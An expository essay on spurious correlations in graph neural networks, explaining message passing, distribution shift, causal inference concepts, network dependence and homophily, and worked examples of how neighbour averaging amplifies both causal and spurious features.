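# Spurious correlations in graph neural networks, and whether causal representation learning can remove them

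## How graph neural networks learn and why they fail on new data

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that connect some of them. The nodes and edges can be users and friendships in a social network, or atoms and chemical bonds in a molecule. Each node usually carries features, which are numbers that describe it, such as a user's age or the chemical element of an atom. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that uses the features and edges to predict a label, which is a property of a node or of the whole graph.

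Graph neural networks often do worse on data from a new place, a later period or an unfamiliar chemical family. One explanation is that they learn correlations that do not come from the causes of the label, and that these correlations no longer hold when the setting changes. Many researchers have therefore proposed learning a representation that keeps only the causal or stable part of the input, and predicting from that.

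### Message passing

Most graph neural networks work in rounds, or layers. In each layer every node updates its representation, a list of numbers that starts out as its features, by combining it with the representations of its neighbours. This step is message passing. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, write it in a form that keeps the node and its neighbours apart:

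$$m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j, \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(W_1 h_i + W_2\, m_i + b\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation of node $i$ before the layer, $h_i^{\text{new}}$ is its representation afterwards, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $m_i$ is the sum of their representations. Each layer has its own weights, with $W_1$ for the node itself and $W_2$ for its neighbours. The term $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Suppose each node is represented by a single number, and a user with the value 1 has two friends with the values 2 and 3. If $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the user's new value is 1 + 0.5 × (2 + 3) = 3.5.

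If the learned weights $W_2$ were zero in every layer, the edges would have no effect on the prediction. Some designs rule this out. The graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most common designs, uses the same weights for a node and its neighbours, so it cannot ignore the neighbours without ignoring the node too.

In node classification, each node has a label. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting whether users of a social network like playing basketball. The graph neural network trains on the labels of some users and predicts the rest. In graph classification, each whole graph has one label. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of datasets for testing graph models on shifted data, includes molecules labeled by whether they can inhibit HIV replication. To classify a graph, the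 neural network combines the final node representations, for example by adding them up, and a last linear step turns the result into a prediction.

The first layer of a graph neural network combines a node's features with those of its direct neighbours, and the second brings in the neighbours of those neighbours. With $L$ layers, the prediction for node $v$ depends only on the nodes within $L$ steps of $v$, their features and the edges among them. This neighbourhood is called the ego-graph of $v$, written $G_v$, and it is the model's actual input in node classification. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses ego-graphs to split one large graph into many training examples, with a pair $(G_v, y_v)$ of ego-graph and label for each node. The paper treats the labels as independent given the ego-graphs. This is a simplification, since friends in a social network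 have overlapping ego-graphs and may also influence each other's labels, for example by persuading each other to play basketball.

### Ordinary training

The usual way to choose the weights is to minimise the average error on the training data. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM); "ordinary training" is the plainer name. For node classification the quantity to minimise is

$$-\frac{1}{|V_{tr}|} \sum_{v \in V_{tr}} \log p_\theta(y_v \mid G_v)$$

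where $V_{tr}$ is the set of training nodes and $p_\theta(y_v \mid G_v)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the correct label. A correct label with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Any pattern that raises the probability of the correct labels on the training nodes lowers this average, whatever the reason for the pattern.

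That is harmless as long as new data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that statistical theory then guarantees that suitable algorithms approach the lowest achievable error as data accumulate. The guarantee does not cover data from another distribution.

A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. On graphs, it can affect the node features, the pattern of edges, the size of the graphs, or several of these at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, define the task under shift as finding the predictor with the lowest expected error on the test distribution, which is unknown during training. Wu and colleagues (2022) instead seek the predictor with the lowest error in the worst environment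 that could occur. These goals can favour different models, because the predictor with the lowest worst-case error may have a higher error than another model on the actual test data.

### Environments and two kinds of shift

An environment is the setting that determines the distribution from which a node or graph comes. It might be the species for a network of proteins, or the period of publication for a network of papers that cite one another. If $E$ stands for the environment, $G$ for the ego-graph and $Y$ for the label, then

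$$p(G, Y \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\, p(Y \mid G, E)$$

The first factor is the probability of each ego-graph in an environment, and the second is the probability of each label for a given ego-graph. A change in only the first factor between training and test data is called covariate shift, while a change in the second is called concept shift.

In the basketball example, the training data come from a university network and the test data from LinkedIn, a professional network with many more users who have older friends. This is a covariate shift if users with the same ego-graph are equally likely to like basketball in both networks, and a concept shift if that probability differs.

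Whether a change in the data is a covariate shift or a concept shift can depend on which input features a model uses. Suppose that, on both networks, a user likes basketball with probability 0.8 if their friends love sports and 0.2 otherwise, regardless of the friends' ages. Among users with young friends, 90% have friends who love sports at the university, but only 40% do on LinkedIn. A user with young friends then likes basketball with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 at the university and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 on LinkedIn. The label's relation to the friends' ages has changed, although its relation to their love of sports has not. This is therefore a covariate shift for a model that uses both features correctly, but a concept shift for one that relies on age alone.

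Gui and colleagues build their concept shifts on this pattern. They assume that one part of the input fully determines the label, so only the label's relation to the other parts can change. They also note that tying the label to an irrelevant feature changes which inputs are common, so their concept shifts always include some covariate shift. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) points out that researchers can properly create pure concept shift or pure covariate shift only by using synthetic graphs or adding synthetic features to real ones.

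### Causal vocabulary

The number of storks predicts the human birth rate across Europe reasonably well, but we wouldn't expect adding storks to raise it. Schölkopf and colleagues use this example to distinguish prediction under fixed conditions from prediction after a change. The general reason for the distinction, according to Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), is that a probability distribution contains no information about how it would change if outside conditions changed. That information has to come from causal assumptions.

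A structural causal model states such assumptions as a set of equations, with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a job-training programme. Let $L$ be a person's motivation, $A$ whether the person enrols, and $Y$ whether the person finds work:

$$L = f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad A = f_A(L, \varepsilon_A), \qquad Y = f_Y(L, A, \varepsilon_Y)$$

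The $\varepsilon$ terms stand for everything the model leaves out. Motivation affects both enrolment and employment, so it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

In the diagram, the arrow $A \to Y$ represents the effect of the programme. A second path, $A \leftarrow L \to Y$, also connects $A$ to $Y$. A path between them that begins with an arrow pointing into $A$ is called a backdoor path, and it can carry association that does not come from the effect of $A$.

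Pearl's do-operator expresses an intervention. Writing $do(A = 1)$ means replacing the equation for $A$ with $A = 1$ and leaving the other equations unchanged, as if an official enrolled everybody regardless of motivation. This assumes that the intervention doesn't alter the other equations. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail, for instance when treatment changes people's behaviour in ways the model doesn't include.

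If the data include motivation, and no other confounder is at work, one can calculate the result of the intervention without carrying it out:

$$P(Y \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_l P(Y \mid A=a, L=l)\, P(L=l)$$

This is backdoor adjustment. In an invented example, half of a population is motivated. Of the motivated people, 80% enrol in a programme, and 70% of those who enrol find work, compared with 60% of those who don't. Of the unmotivated people, 20% enrol, and 40% of those who enrol find work, compared with 30% of those who don't. Without adjustment, 64% of enrolled people and 36% of the others find work, a gap of 28 points. Adjusted for motivation, the figures are 55% and 45%. The programme therefore adds 10 points, and the other 18 arise because motivated people enrol more often. The calculation requires both enrolled and unenrolled people at every level of motivation, a condition called positivity.

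Now suppose nobody recorded motivation. In one possible model the programme produces the whole 28-point gap, while in another it has no effect and motivation produces the gap. Both models can generate exactly the same records of who enrolled and who found work, so the effect is not identified, and a larger sample would not help to choose between them. In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for that quantity.

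Wu and colleagues (2024) draw a similar diagram for graphs, with the environment $E$ in place of motivation. A university setting makes both young friends and an interest in basketball common, which opens the backdoor path $G \leftarrow E \to Y$. They aim to predict the label $Y$ under $do(G)$, which removes the influence of $E$ on $G$. But $E$ is often missing from graph datasets, so the problem resembles the version of the job-training example in which motivation is missing.

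### Causal representation learning, strict and loose

The job-training model starts from variables that somebody has already chosen and measured, but raw data such as images rarely come in that form. Schölkopf and colleagues use "causal representation learning" to mean discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) distinguishes this from causal discovery, which looks for the unknown arrows between given variables, and from causal reasoning, which uses a given causal model to answer questions.

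Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give the strict sense in mathematical form. Hidden variables $Z^*_1, \ldots, Z^*_D$ follow a structural causal model, and an unknown function mixes them into the observation, $X = g^*(Z^*)$. The learner has only $X$ and must produce a representation $Z$ such that

$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big), \qquad j = 1, \ldots, D$$

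where $\pi$ reorders the variables and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of a single variable. If the hidden variables are temperature and pressure, a representation that lists pressure first and gives temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius is a success. One whose first coordinate is a blend of the two is a failure. A weaker version, block-level identification, allows blending within a group of variables but not between groups.

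Papers on graphs often use the same name for a looser aim. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGRL*, apply it to a line of work with two branches. One seeks representations that are stable across environments, and the other uses structural causal models and backdoor adjustment to remove confounding. Neither branch has to recover the individual hidden variables. For the first, the 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues spells out what the representation $r$ of a node must satisfy:

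$$p(y \mid r, e) = p(y \mid r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = c^*(r) + n$$

The left-hand condition, invariance, means that once $r$ is fixed, the environment $e$ gives no further information about the label. The right-hand condition, sufficiency, means that the label is a function of $r$ plus independent noise $n$, so $r$ contains all the information useful for predicting the label.

Such an invariant representation need not be causal. A user's posts about last night's game are an effect of liking basketball, not a cause. If the posts predicted the label in the same way on every network, a representation that included them could meet both conditions. This may not harm prediction, but finding an invariant representation does not show what causes the label.

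### The claim in three premises

The hope behind this work, as Lu and colleagues state it, is that a model that identifies the part of the representation governed by stable causal mechanisms will stay reliable when correlations tied to the environment change. The argument for using such methods on graphs has three premises.

1. Spurious correlations cause a large share of the failures on new data.
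2. The invariant part can be recovered from the data available.
3. Predicting from that part alone does better on new data.

Wu and colleagues (2024) hold a strong form of Premise 1, attributing the failure mainly to confounding by the hidden environment. But the failure may have other causes. LinkedIn may have users with thousands of contacts while the university had none, and a graph neural network can make poor predictions for such users even if it learned nothing spurious. The real causes of liking basketball may also differ between the two populations, so a relation that was genuine at the university may not hold elsewhere.

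Premise 2 concerns identification. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the problem has no solution without prior knowledge or structural assumptions, because the training data cover only a few environments. In node classification, the data are usually a single graph with no record of which environment each node belongs to. If having young friends and having sports-loving friends always go together at the one university in the training data, more data from that university will never separate the two. Separating them requires an outside assumption, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

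Premise 3 could fail even if the other two held. If many profiles contain nothing about sports, the friends' ages carry information about the label that the stable features lack. Leaving age out should help on LinkedIn, where the old correlation is misleading, but it would reduce accuracy at a second university much like the first.

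## What makes a correlation on a graph spurious

Whether spurious correlations cause much of the failure on new data depends on what counts as spurious. A correlation between an input and a label is spurious if it does not come from the label's causes. Several mechanisms produce such correlations on graphs, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Let $X$ be a feature of a node or its neighbours, and $Y$ the node's label.

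### Common causes, effects of the label, selection and chance

The most familiar mechanism is confounding by a common cause such as the environment, $X \leftarrow E \to Y$. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) gives the example of two college students, Cam and Sam, who move to the same neighbourhood, where fast-food restaurants then replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly, and Sam some months later. To someone who sees only the friendship and the two weights, Cam's gain appears to have caused Sam's. A graph neural network could use Cam's weight to predict Sam's, but the same rule would fail for friends who live in different neighbourhoods.

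A feature can also be an effect of the label, $Y \to X$, as when users post about last night's game because they like basketball. Suppose half the users at a university like basketball, and 60% of them post about games, compared with 10% of the others. A user who posts about games then has an 86% probability of liking basketball. On a network with the same posting habits but where only 10% of users like basketball, the probability is 40%. A post is much weaker evidence on the second network, even though liking basketball affects posting in the same way on both.

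Selection creates a correlation when the feature and the label both affect which nodes or edges enter the data. The diagram is $X \to S \leftarrow Y$, where $X$ is the feature, $Y$ is the label, and $S$ is being recorded. Statisticians call a common effect such as $S$ a collider. Suppose half the people in a town are young and half like basketball, independently of each other, and the users of a sports app are exactly the people who are young, like basketball, or both. Half of the young users like basketball, but all of the older users do, because older people who don't like it aren't on the app. A model trained on these users would learn that young people are less likely than older people to like basketball, which is false in the town.

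The choice of which nodes to label can have a similar effect. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Graph Neural Networks with Agnostic Label Selection Bias*, suggest that researchers who label a citation network may favour interdisciplinary papers. They simulated this on three citation networks by calculating, for each paper, the share of neighbours whose label differed from its own. Papers with at least the average share had a selection probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the strength of the bias, and the rest had 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 respectively. With 20 training papers per class, the test accuracy of two standard graph neural networks fell steadily as the bias grew. The experiment shows that biased labelling lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from spurious correlations, because favouring papers that differ from their neighbours also hides a real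 pattern, that papers mostly cite others in their own field.

With only 20 labelled nodes per class, a feature can also correlate with the label by chance, even if no causal arrows connect them. *SCL-GNN* (Zhang and Dai, 2026) lists 1,433 features for each paper in Cora, one of the three citation networks. If each feature were a coin flip unrelated to the label, any given feature would have about a 2% chance of being present in at least 15 of a class's 20 labelled papers, so about 30 features would appear typical of that class by luck. Cora's real features are words, most of them rare, so the actual number would differ. With 200 labelled papers per class, a coin-flip feature would almost never be present in at least three quarters of them.

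### Dependence along the edges

Two variables, $X$ and $Y$, can appear associated in a network of thousands of nodes even if neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, call this a spurious association due to dependence. It can arise when nearby nodes tend to have similar values of $X$ and, separately, similar values of $Y$. A diagram of this case has links between $X_i$ and $X_j$ and between $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ for neighbouring nodes $i$ and $j$, but none between any $X$ and any $Y$.

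Their toy example has people numbered from 1 to $n$. One coin flip decides whether $X$ rises or falls with the number, and a separate flip decides the same for $Y$. The association between $X$ and $Y$ is positive if both rise or both fall, and negative otherwise. Each case has a probability of one half, so the association averages zero over many repetitions, but it is not zero in any single dataset. Adding more people doesn't help, because the dataset still contains only one flip of each coin. The mistake is to treat one draw of the two whole vectors $(\mathbf{X}, \mathbf{Y})$ as if it were $n$ independent draws of a pair $(X, Y)$.

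Data from many independent networks would solve the problem, since about half would show a positive association and half a negative one, but it wouldn't solve confounding. If new fast-food restaurants raised the weights of both friends in each of a thousand towns, the association would be positive on average, and data from a thousand more towns would only strengthen the evidence for it.

Real networks should be less extreme than the coin-flip example. Lee and Ogburn simulated values that spread from neighbour to neighbour, with $X$ and $Y$ independent of each other, and regressed $Y$ on $X$ in 500 datasets per setting. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true coefficient, zero, in about 95% of datasets. The intervals contained zero in 94.8% of datasets without shared dependence, and in 88.6%, 79.2% and 71.0% in three settings with increasing dependence. The average estimate stayed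 very close to zero throughout, but with the strongest dependence the estimates varied more than twice as much as the usual formula implied.

That formula assumes that every node brings new information, whereas neighbours' values partly repeat each other. Ogburn expresses the loss, for estimating an average, as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + b_n/\sigma^2}, \qquad b_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{cov}(Y_i, Y_j)$$

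where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single node's value. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a node's covariances with all the others add up to 9 on average, 1,000 nodes are worth only 100 independent ones.

Lee and Ogburn then turned to the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 and has enrolled more than 15,000 people from one Massachusetts town. Papers based on its data usually treat the participants as independent, although many are relatives, spouses or neighbours. To test this, the authors used Moran's $I$, a statistic that is large when connected people have similar values:

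$$I = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(y_i - \bar{y})(y_j - \bar{y})}{S_0 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 / n}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ share a tie and 0 otherwise, $S_0$ is the sum of all the $A_{ij}$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average value. Shuffling the values among the nodes while keeping the ties fixed shows how large $I$ would be by chance.

They tested the regressions of five published papers on heart disease and related conditions for dependence, and found the strongest evidence of it in two. One of these was about obesity and the mass of the heart's left ventricle. This mass was more similar among connected people than chance would readily explain (p = 0.01 for men and 0.02 for women). Body mass index also clustered among men (p = 0.05), though the evidence for women was weaker (p = 0.13).

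Lee and Ogburn also repeated, in simplified form, an analysis from Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler's 2007 study, which had reported that obesity spreads through social ties. Participants' obesity, their siblings' earlier obesity and the regression's errors all clustered on the network, each with a p-value below 0.01. Clustered errors violate the assumption of independence, so the published margins of error may be too narrow. The clustering doesn't show that the findings are false, and Lee and Ogburn don't claim that it does.

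Researchers can correct for the dependence between nodes if they know how strongly each pair depends on each other. *Disentangling network dependence among multiple variables* (Dong, Zigler and Lee, 2025) adapts pre-whitening from time series analysis, where statisticians have known of such "nonsense" correlations since the 1920s. If $V$ is the matrix of covariances between nodes, the method replaces $\mathbf{X}$ with $V^{-1/2}\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ with $V^{-1/2}\mathbf{Y}$. This removes the correlation between nodes, so researchers can then run an ordinary regression. But $V$ can also include correlations between nodes that share no edge. In a ten-node example in which neighbours influence each other, nodes two steps apart were correlated after one round of influence, and almost all connected pairs were correlated after two.

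Lee and Ogburn tried a related correction on their simulated data. It largely worked when they used the true covariances, but even slight errors in the covariances made the confidence intervals unreliable again. The correction largely failed on the heart-mass data, where they had only the recorded ties to work from.

Adjusting for people's measured characteristics doesn't remove the problem either, and may make it worse. Matching pairs treated people with untreated people who have similar characteristics. Similar people are often close in the network, so matching can bring together neighbours whose treatments and outcomes are already alike. In *Network-Constrained Matching and Randomization-Based Inference for Causal Effects*, Dong and Lee (2026) therefore allow matches only between people more than a chosen number of steps apart.

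In their simulations with strong dependence and no real effect, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so 24.2% of the time with plain regression. When the tests ignored dependence between matched groups, the rate was 18.0% after matching on characteristics alone and 19.6% after matching with the distance rule. When the tests used the true covariances, these rates fell to 7.8% and 5.8%. The distance rule helped a little in that case, but most of the improvement came from knowing the dependence.

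Dong and Lee also re-examined the link between obesity and heart mass, using 2,347 Framingham participants. When they matched participants on characteristics and used a standard test, the p-value was about $10^{-8}$. With the distance rule, the worst-case p-value was 0.625, which assumes the largest covariances between matched groups that the design allows. The result remained significant if the covariances were below 5% of that maximum.

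The same problem affects prediction. A graph neural network trained on one graph can learn an association whose direction arose by chance, and that direction may be reversed in a separate graph.

### Homophily, contagion and a person's own traits

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that without strong assumptions, observational data cannot separate contagion, homophily and the effects of people's own traits. The paper gives the example of a boy named Ian who is asked, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might answer yes for several reasons. Joey's example might inspire him, which is contagion. Or both might be thrill-seekers who became friends through a love of roller coasters, which is homophily. In the second case, restraining Joey would not stop Ian, because Ian's own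 trait makes him jump.

Let $U_i$ be Ian's unrecorded taste for thrills, $U_j$ Joey's, $A_{ij}$ the friendship, and $Y_i(t)$ whether Ian jumps at time $t$. Even without contagion, this path connects Joey's earlier jump to Ian's later one:

$$Y_j(t-1) \leftarrow U_j \to A_{ij} \leftarrow U_i \to Y_i(t)$$

The friendship is a collider, because both boys' tastes affect it. A study that looks only at friends selects on this collider and so opens the path. Among friends, Joey's jump is evidence of Joey's taste for thrills, and therefore of Ian's taste and behaviour. Controlling for Ian's earlier behaviour doesn't close the path, and neither does assuming that all the relations are linear. Ignoring who is friends with whom is no general solution, because, as Clark (2026) points out in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, it leaves a backdoor path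 open through the same hidden traits.

Christakis and Fowler had hoped that one-sided friendships would help separate influence from similarity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity is the same in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested the idea on simulated networks of 400 people who had a hidden trait but no influence on each other. People tended to name friends with middling values of the trait, and the outcome changed less with the trait at middling values than at extreme ones. Together, these conditions made the two directions differ, and in about 77% of 5,000 runs the difference had the sign that influence would produce.

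Homophily and contagion can also make a personal trait seem to affect people's choices when it doesn't. In another simulation, people with the same trait are more likely to be connected, and each person's initial choice is set by a coin flip. At each step, one random person copies a random neighbour or, very rarely, does the opposite. The trait never affects the choice. Yet in the run Shalizi and Thomas present, the choice became significantly associated with the trait, and later the association became significant in the opposite direction. This resembles Lee and Ogburn's coin flips because trait and choice both cluster on the same network, and each choice is matched with a trait by chance.

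The distinction matters for a graph neural network when the way people form ties changes. Suppose friends at a university tend to share a liking for basketball. If this is because friends influence each other, and LinkedIn contacts also influence each other, a contact's taste is still a useful clue on LinkedIn. If students instead choose friends who already like basketball, while LinkedIn users choose contacts by profession, the clue loses most of its value. The university data could look the same in both cases.

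Certain assumptions would separate the mechanisms. Contagion becomes identifiable if the data capture all the traits that affect the outcome, or all those that affect the ties. The network itself can sometimes stand in for missing traits. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, consider the case where each person belongs to one of a few hidden communities, and the probability of a tie depends only on the two people's communities. One can then infer the communities from the pattern of ties and control for them:

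$$Y_{i,t+1} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 Y_{i,t} + \beta \sum_j A_{ij} Y_{j,t} + \gamma^T \hat{C}_i + \eta$$

Here $\hat{C}_i$ is the inferred community, $\beta$ is the strength of influence and $\eta$ is noise. The probability of putting anyone in the wrong community shrinks exponentially as the network grows, so the estimate of $\beta$ approaches its true value. This requires that the communities capture every trait that affects ties, and that once the community is known, a neighbour's behaviour does not help predict a person's other lasting traits. Shalizi and McFowland stress that researchers must justify these assumptions from knowledge of each case.

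Other methods rely on different assumptions. *Improving control over unobservables with network data* (2025) assumes homophily in the unobserved traits but no particular form for the outcome equation. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021) uses two kinds of additional variables associated with the hidden confounders.

Clark instead asks how strong hidden homophily would have to be to explain away an association. The example is the US House of Representatives' vote on a bank rescue in 2008. The House rejected the bill, then passed an amended version four days later after 58 members switched from no to yes. The votes of connected members suggest contagion, and this result holds if hidden homophily is mild, but not if it is moderate or strong.

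### Causal relations and stable relations

A correlation can be non-causal and still hold everywhere. In another of Ogburn's examples, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because injuries have ended their running, and both then gain weight. Pat's gain does not cause Lee's. But if injured runners at every college befriend each other and gain weight in the same way, one friend's weight gain will help predict the other's at all of them. A model without this information would be less accurate. The association would mislead only someone who wanted to intervene, for instance by putting Pat on a diet to help Lee.

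Fan and colleagues define stability without reference to causes. They divide a node's representation into stable variables $S$ and unstable variables $V$, and require that in both training and test data

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid S = s, V = v) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid S = s)$$

Once the stable variables are known, the unstable ones do not change the expected label. Under this definition, Pat's weight gain could count as stable.

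A causal relation can also vary in strength from place to place. Suppose an invitation from a friend raises the probability that a student takes up basketball from 0.3 to 0.6 at a university with free courts, but only from 0.3 to 0.35 at one without. The invitation is a cause at both universities, but a method that keeps only relations with the same strength everywhere would discard it. One possible solution is to give the model the availability of free courts as an input, because an invitation has the same effect at universities with the same availability. This helps only if the data record the availability of free courts and the training universities include both kinds.

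Zhang and Dai use a looser definition of "spurious" in SCL-GNN, a method that adjusts a trained graph neural network to rely less on spurious features. They call a feature spurious if it occurs with more than one class and cannot help the model predict the node's label correctly. In their example, many students in a network of researchers work on AI, and a model that learns this link may misclassify an AI researcher in industry who is not a student. They stress that this can happen even if training and test data have the same distribution.

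The two parts of this definition don't fit together well. Almost any imperfect clue, even a genuine cause, occurs with more than one class. If students are more likely to work on AI in both the training and test data, knowing that someone is a student helps on average, even though it misleads in individual cases. Without a shift between training and test data, the clearest harm comes from chance patterns, which disappear in a larger sample.

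SCL-GNN also measures spuriousness without identifying causes. It counts a correlation between a node's representation and the model's own class scores as spurious when the two are strongly dependent but the representation has little influence on the scores. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion and estimates influence with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients. A genuine cause could fit this pattern if the model relied on a closely correlated feature instead. SCL-GNN scored higher than four competing methods on shifted data, but better accuracy does not show that the features it suppressed were non-causal.

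### What a comparison of environments can detect

Many methods for removing spurious correlations look for relations that differ between environments. The table covers the best case, in which the data identify each node's environment and every environment has plenty of labelled nodes.

| Source of the correlation | Diagram | Could comparing environments reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | $X \leftarrow E \to Y$ | Yes, if the common cause or its effects differ enough between environments to change the correlation |
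| Effect of the label | $Y \to X$ | Only if the label's frequency, or the way it produces the feature, differs |
| Selection of nodes or edges | $X \to S \leftarrow Y$ | Only if the selection has different effects in different environments; a bias common to all of them stays hidden |
| Chance pattern in a small labelled set | No arrows | Yes, but so would more labels from the same environment |
| Dependence along edges | Links among the $X$s and among the $Y$s, none between them | Yes, if the environments are many separate networks; not reliably if they are parts of one connected network |
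| Non-causal relation that is the same everywhere | Any non-causal diagram | No |
| Causal relation whose strength changes | $X \to Y$, with a strength that depends on $E$ | The comparison would flag it, although it is not spurious |

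## How message passing picks up spurious correlations

A spurious correlation does little harm if it is too weak for a model to rely on, but message passing can make a weak correlation strong by combining the features of many neighbours.

### Averaging over neighbours

In an invented example, each node has a label $Y$ of +1 or −1, both equally common, and a spurious feature $X$ that equals the label plus noise. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 and is independent across nodes. Each node has 16 neighbours, and each neighbour shares the node's label with probability 0.9.

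For a node with label +1, the feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(1/2) \approx 0.69$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing the label from the sign of the node's own feature is therefore correct 69% of the time.

The average of the 16 neighbours' features, by contrast, has a mean of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Each neighbour's feature has variance 4 from the noise and another 0.36 because some neighbours have the opposite label, so the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4.36/16} \approx 0.52$. The sign of the average matches the label with probability $\Phi(0.8/0.52)$, or about 94%.

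If the correlation reverses in the test data, so that $X$ equals $-Y$ plus noise, accuracy falls to 31% using the node's own feature and to 6% using the average. The average does worse because averaging removes most of the noise, which often makes a guess from a single feature correct by accident.

*Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) derives the general form of this effect. If nodes of the same class share an edge with probability $p$ and nodes of different classes with probability $q$, averaging multiplies the distance between the two class means by $(p-q)/(p+q)$, which is 0.8 in the example. It also divides the variance by roughly the number of neighbours. Averaging can therefore hurt when edges are only weakly related to the label. If neighbours shared a label with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the average would be right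 only 64% of the time, less often than the node's own feature.

The same paper proves that a linear classifier trained on averaged features also works on new graphs with different values of $p$ and $q$, as long as same-class edges remain clearly more common. But this result requires each class to keep the same distribution of features, which a reversed correlation would change.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why $X$ correlates with the label, so a causal feature with the same amount of noise would also go from 69% to 94%. Job, Tao and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Neighbourhood Learning for Invariant Graph Representations* that traditional aggregation tends to amplify spurious patterns. Aggregation does amplify them in this example, but it amplifies causal patterns just as much.

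The effect does not require learned message passing either. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (2026) describes a method that computes untrained summaries of the neighbours' features, such as the mean and the maximum, and passes them to an ordinary classifier. It rivals graph neural networks, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the aggregation itself.

### What tips the balance

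Most datasets contain both causal and spurious features, so their relative strength matters. Let a causal feature $C$ and a spurious feature $S$ each equal the label plus independent noise. The best linear rule weights each feature by one over its noise variance. The relative weights are the same whether the rule uses a node's own features or its neighbours' averages, because averaging reduces the noise in both features by the same factor. The table shows how often the rule predicts the label correctly, before and after the correlation between $S$ and the label reverses.

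| Standard deviation of the noise | Own features, before | Own features, after | Neighbours' averages, before | Neighbours' averages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for $C$, 2 for $S$ | 87% | 75% | over 99% | 98% |
| 2 for both | 76% | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 2 for $C$, 1 for $S$ | 87% | 25% | over 99% | 2% |

Averaging almost eliminates the damage from the reversal when the causal feature is stronger, but makes it much worse when the spurious feature is stronger.

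Some researchers think the second case is common. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) argues that the spurious part of a graph is often easier to learn than the causal part, and that neural networks tend towards simpler solutions. Its example is a graph made from patches of a digit image, some of which correlate strongly with the digit without determining it. *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* (2026) makes a similar assumption about a node's neighbourhood, which it divides into a causal subgraph and a spurious one that is easy to learn.

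Noise that neighbours share also matters, because averaging doesn't remove it. If the noise in any two neighbours has a correlation of 0.5, then by Ogburn's formula for effective sample size, 16 neighbours are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Their average is then right 71% of the time, hardly better than the node's own 69%. When a causal and a spurious feature are equally accurate at a single node but only the causal one has this shared noise, the spurious feature is right 94% of the time after averaging and the causal one only 71%. If instead only the spurious feature has the shared noise, averaging favours the causal one.

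Message passing can favour spurious features even more when there is a hidden environment, because neighbours often share it. For example, suppose a social network covers two campuses, and all friendships are within a campus. On one campus 80% of students like basketball, and on the other 20% do. Each student has a feature that equals +1 on the first campus and −1 on the second, plus noise with standard deviation 2. A student's own feature identifies the campus 69% of the time and predicts the student's taste 61% of the time. The average of 16 friends' features identifies the campus 98% of the time and predicts taste 79% of the time, close to the 80% achievable by knowing the campus. If the campuses swapped tastes, accuracy would drop to 39% for the student's own feature and 21% for the average.

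Now suppose that a student's free time also affects their taste, but that friends on the same campus are no more alike in free time or taste than any two students there. Averaging friends' free time then gives no information about the student's own. Message passing strengthens only the spurious clue here, because friends have only their campus in common.

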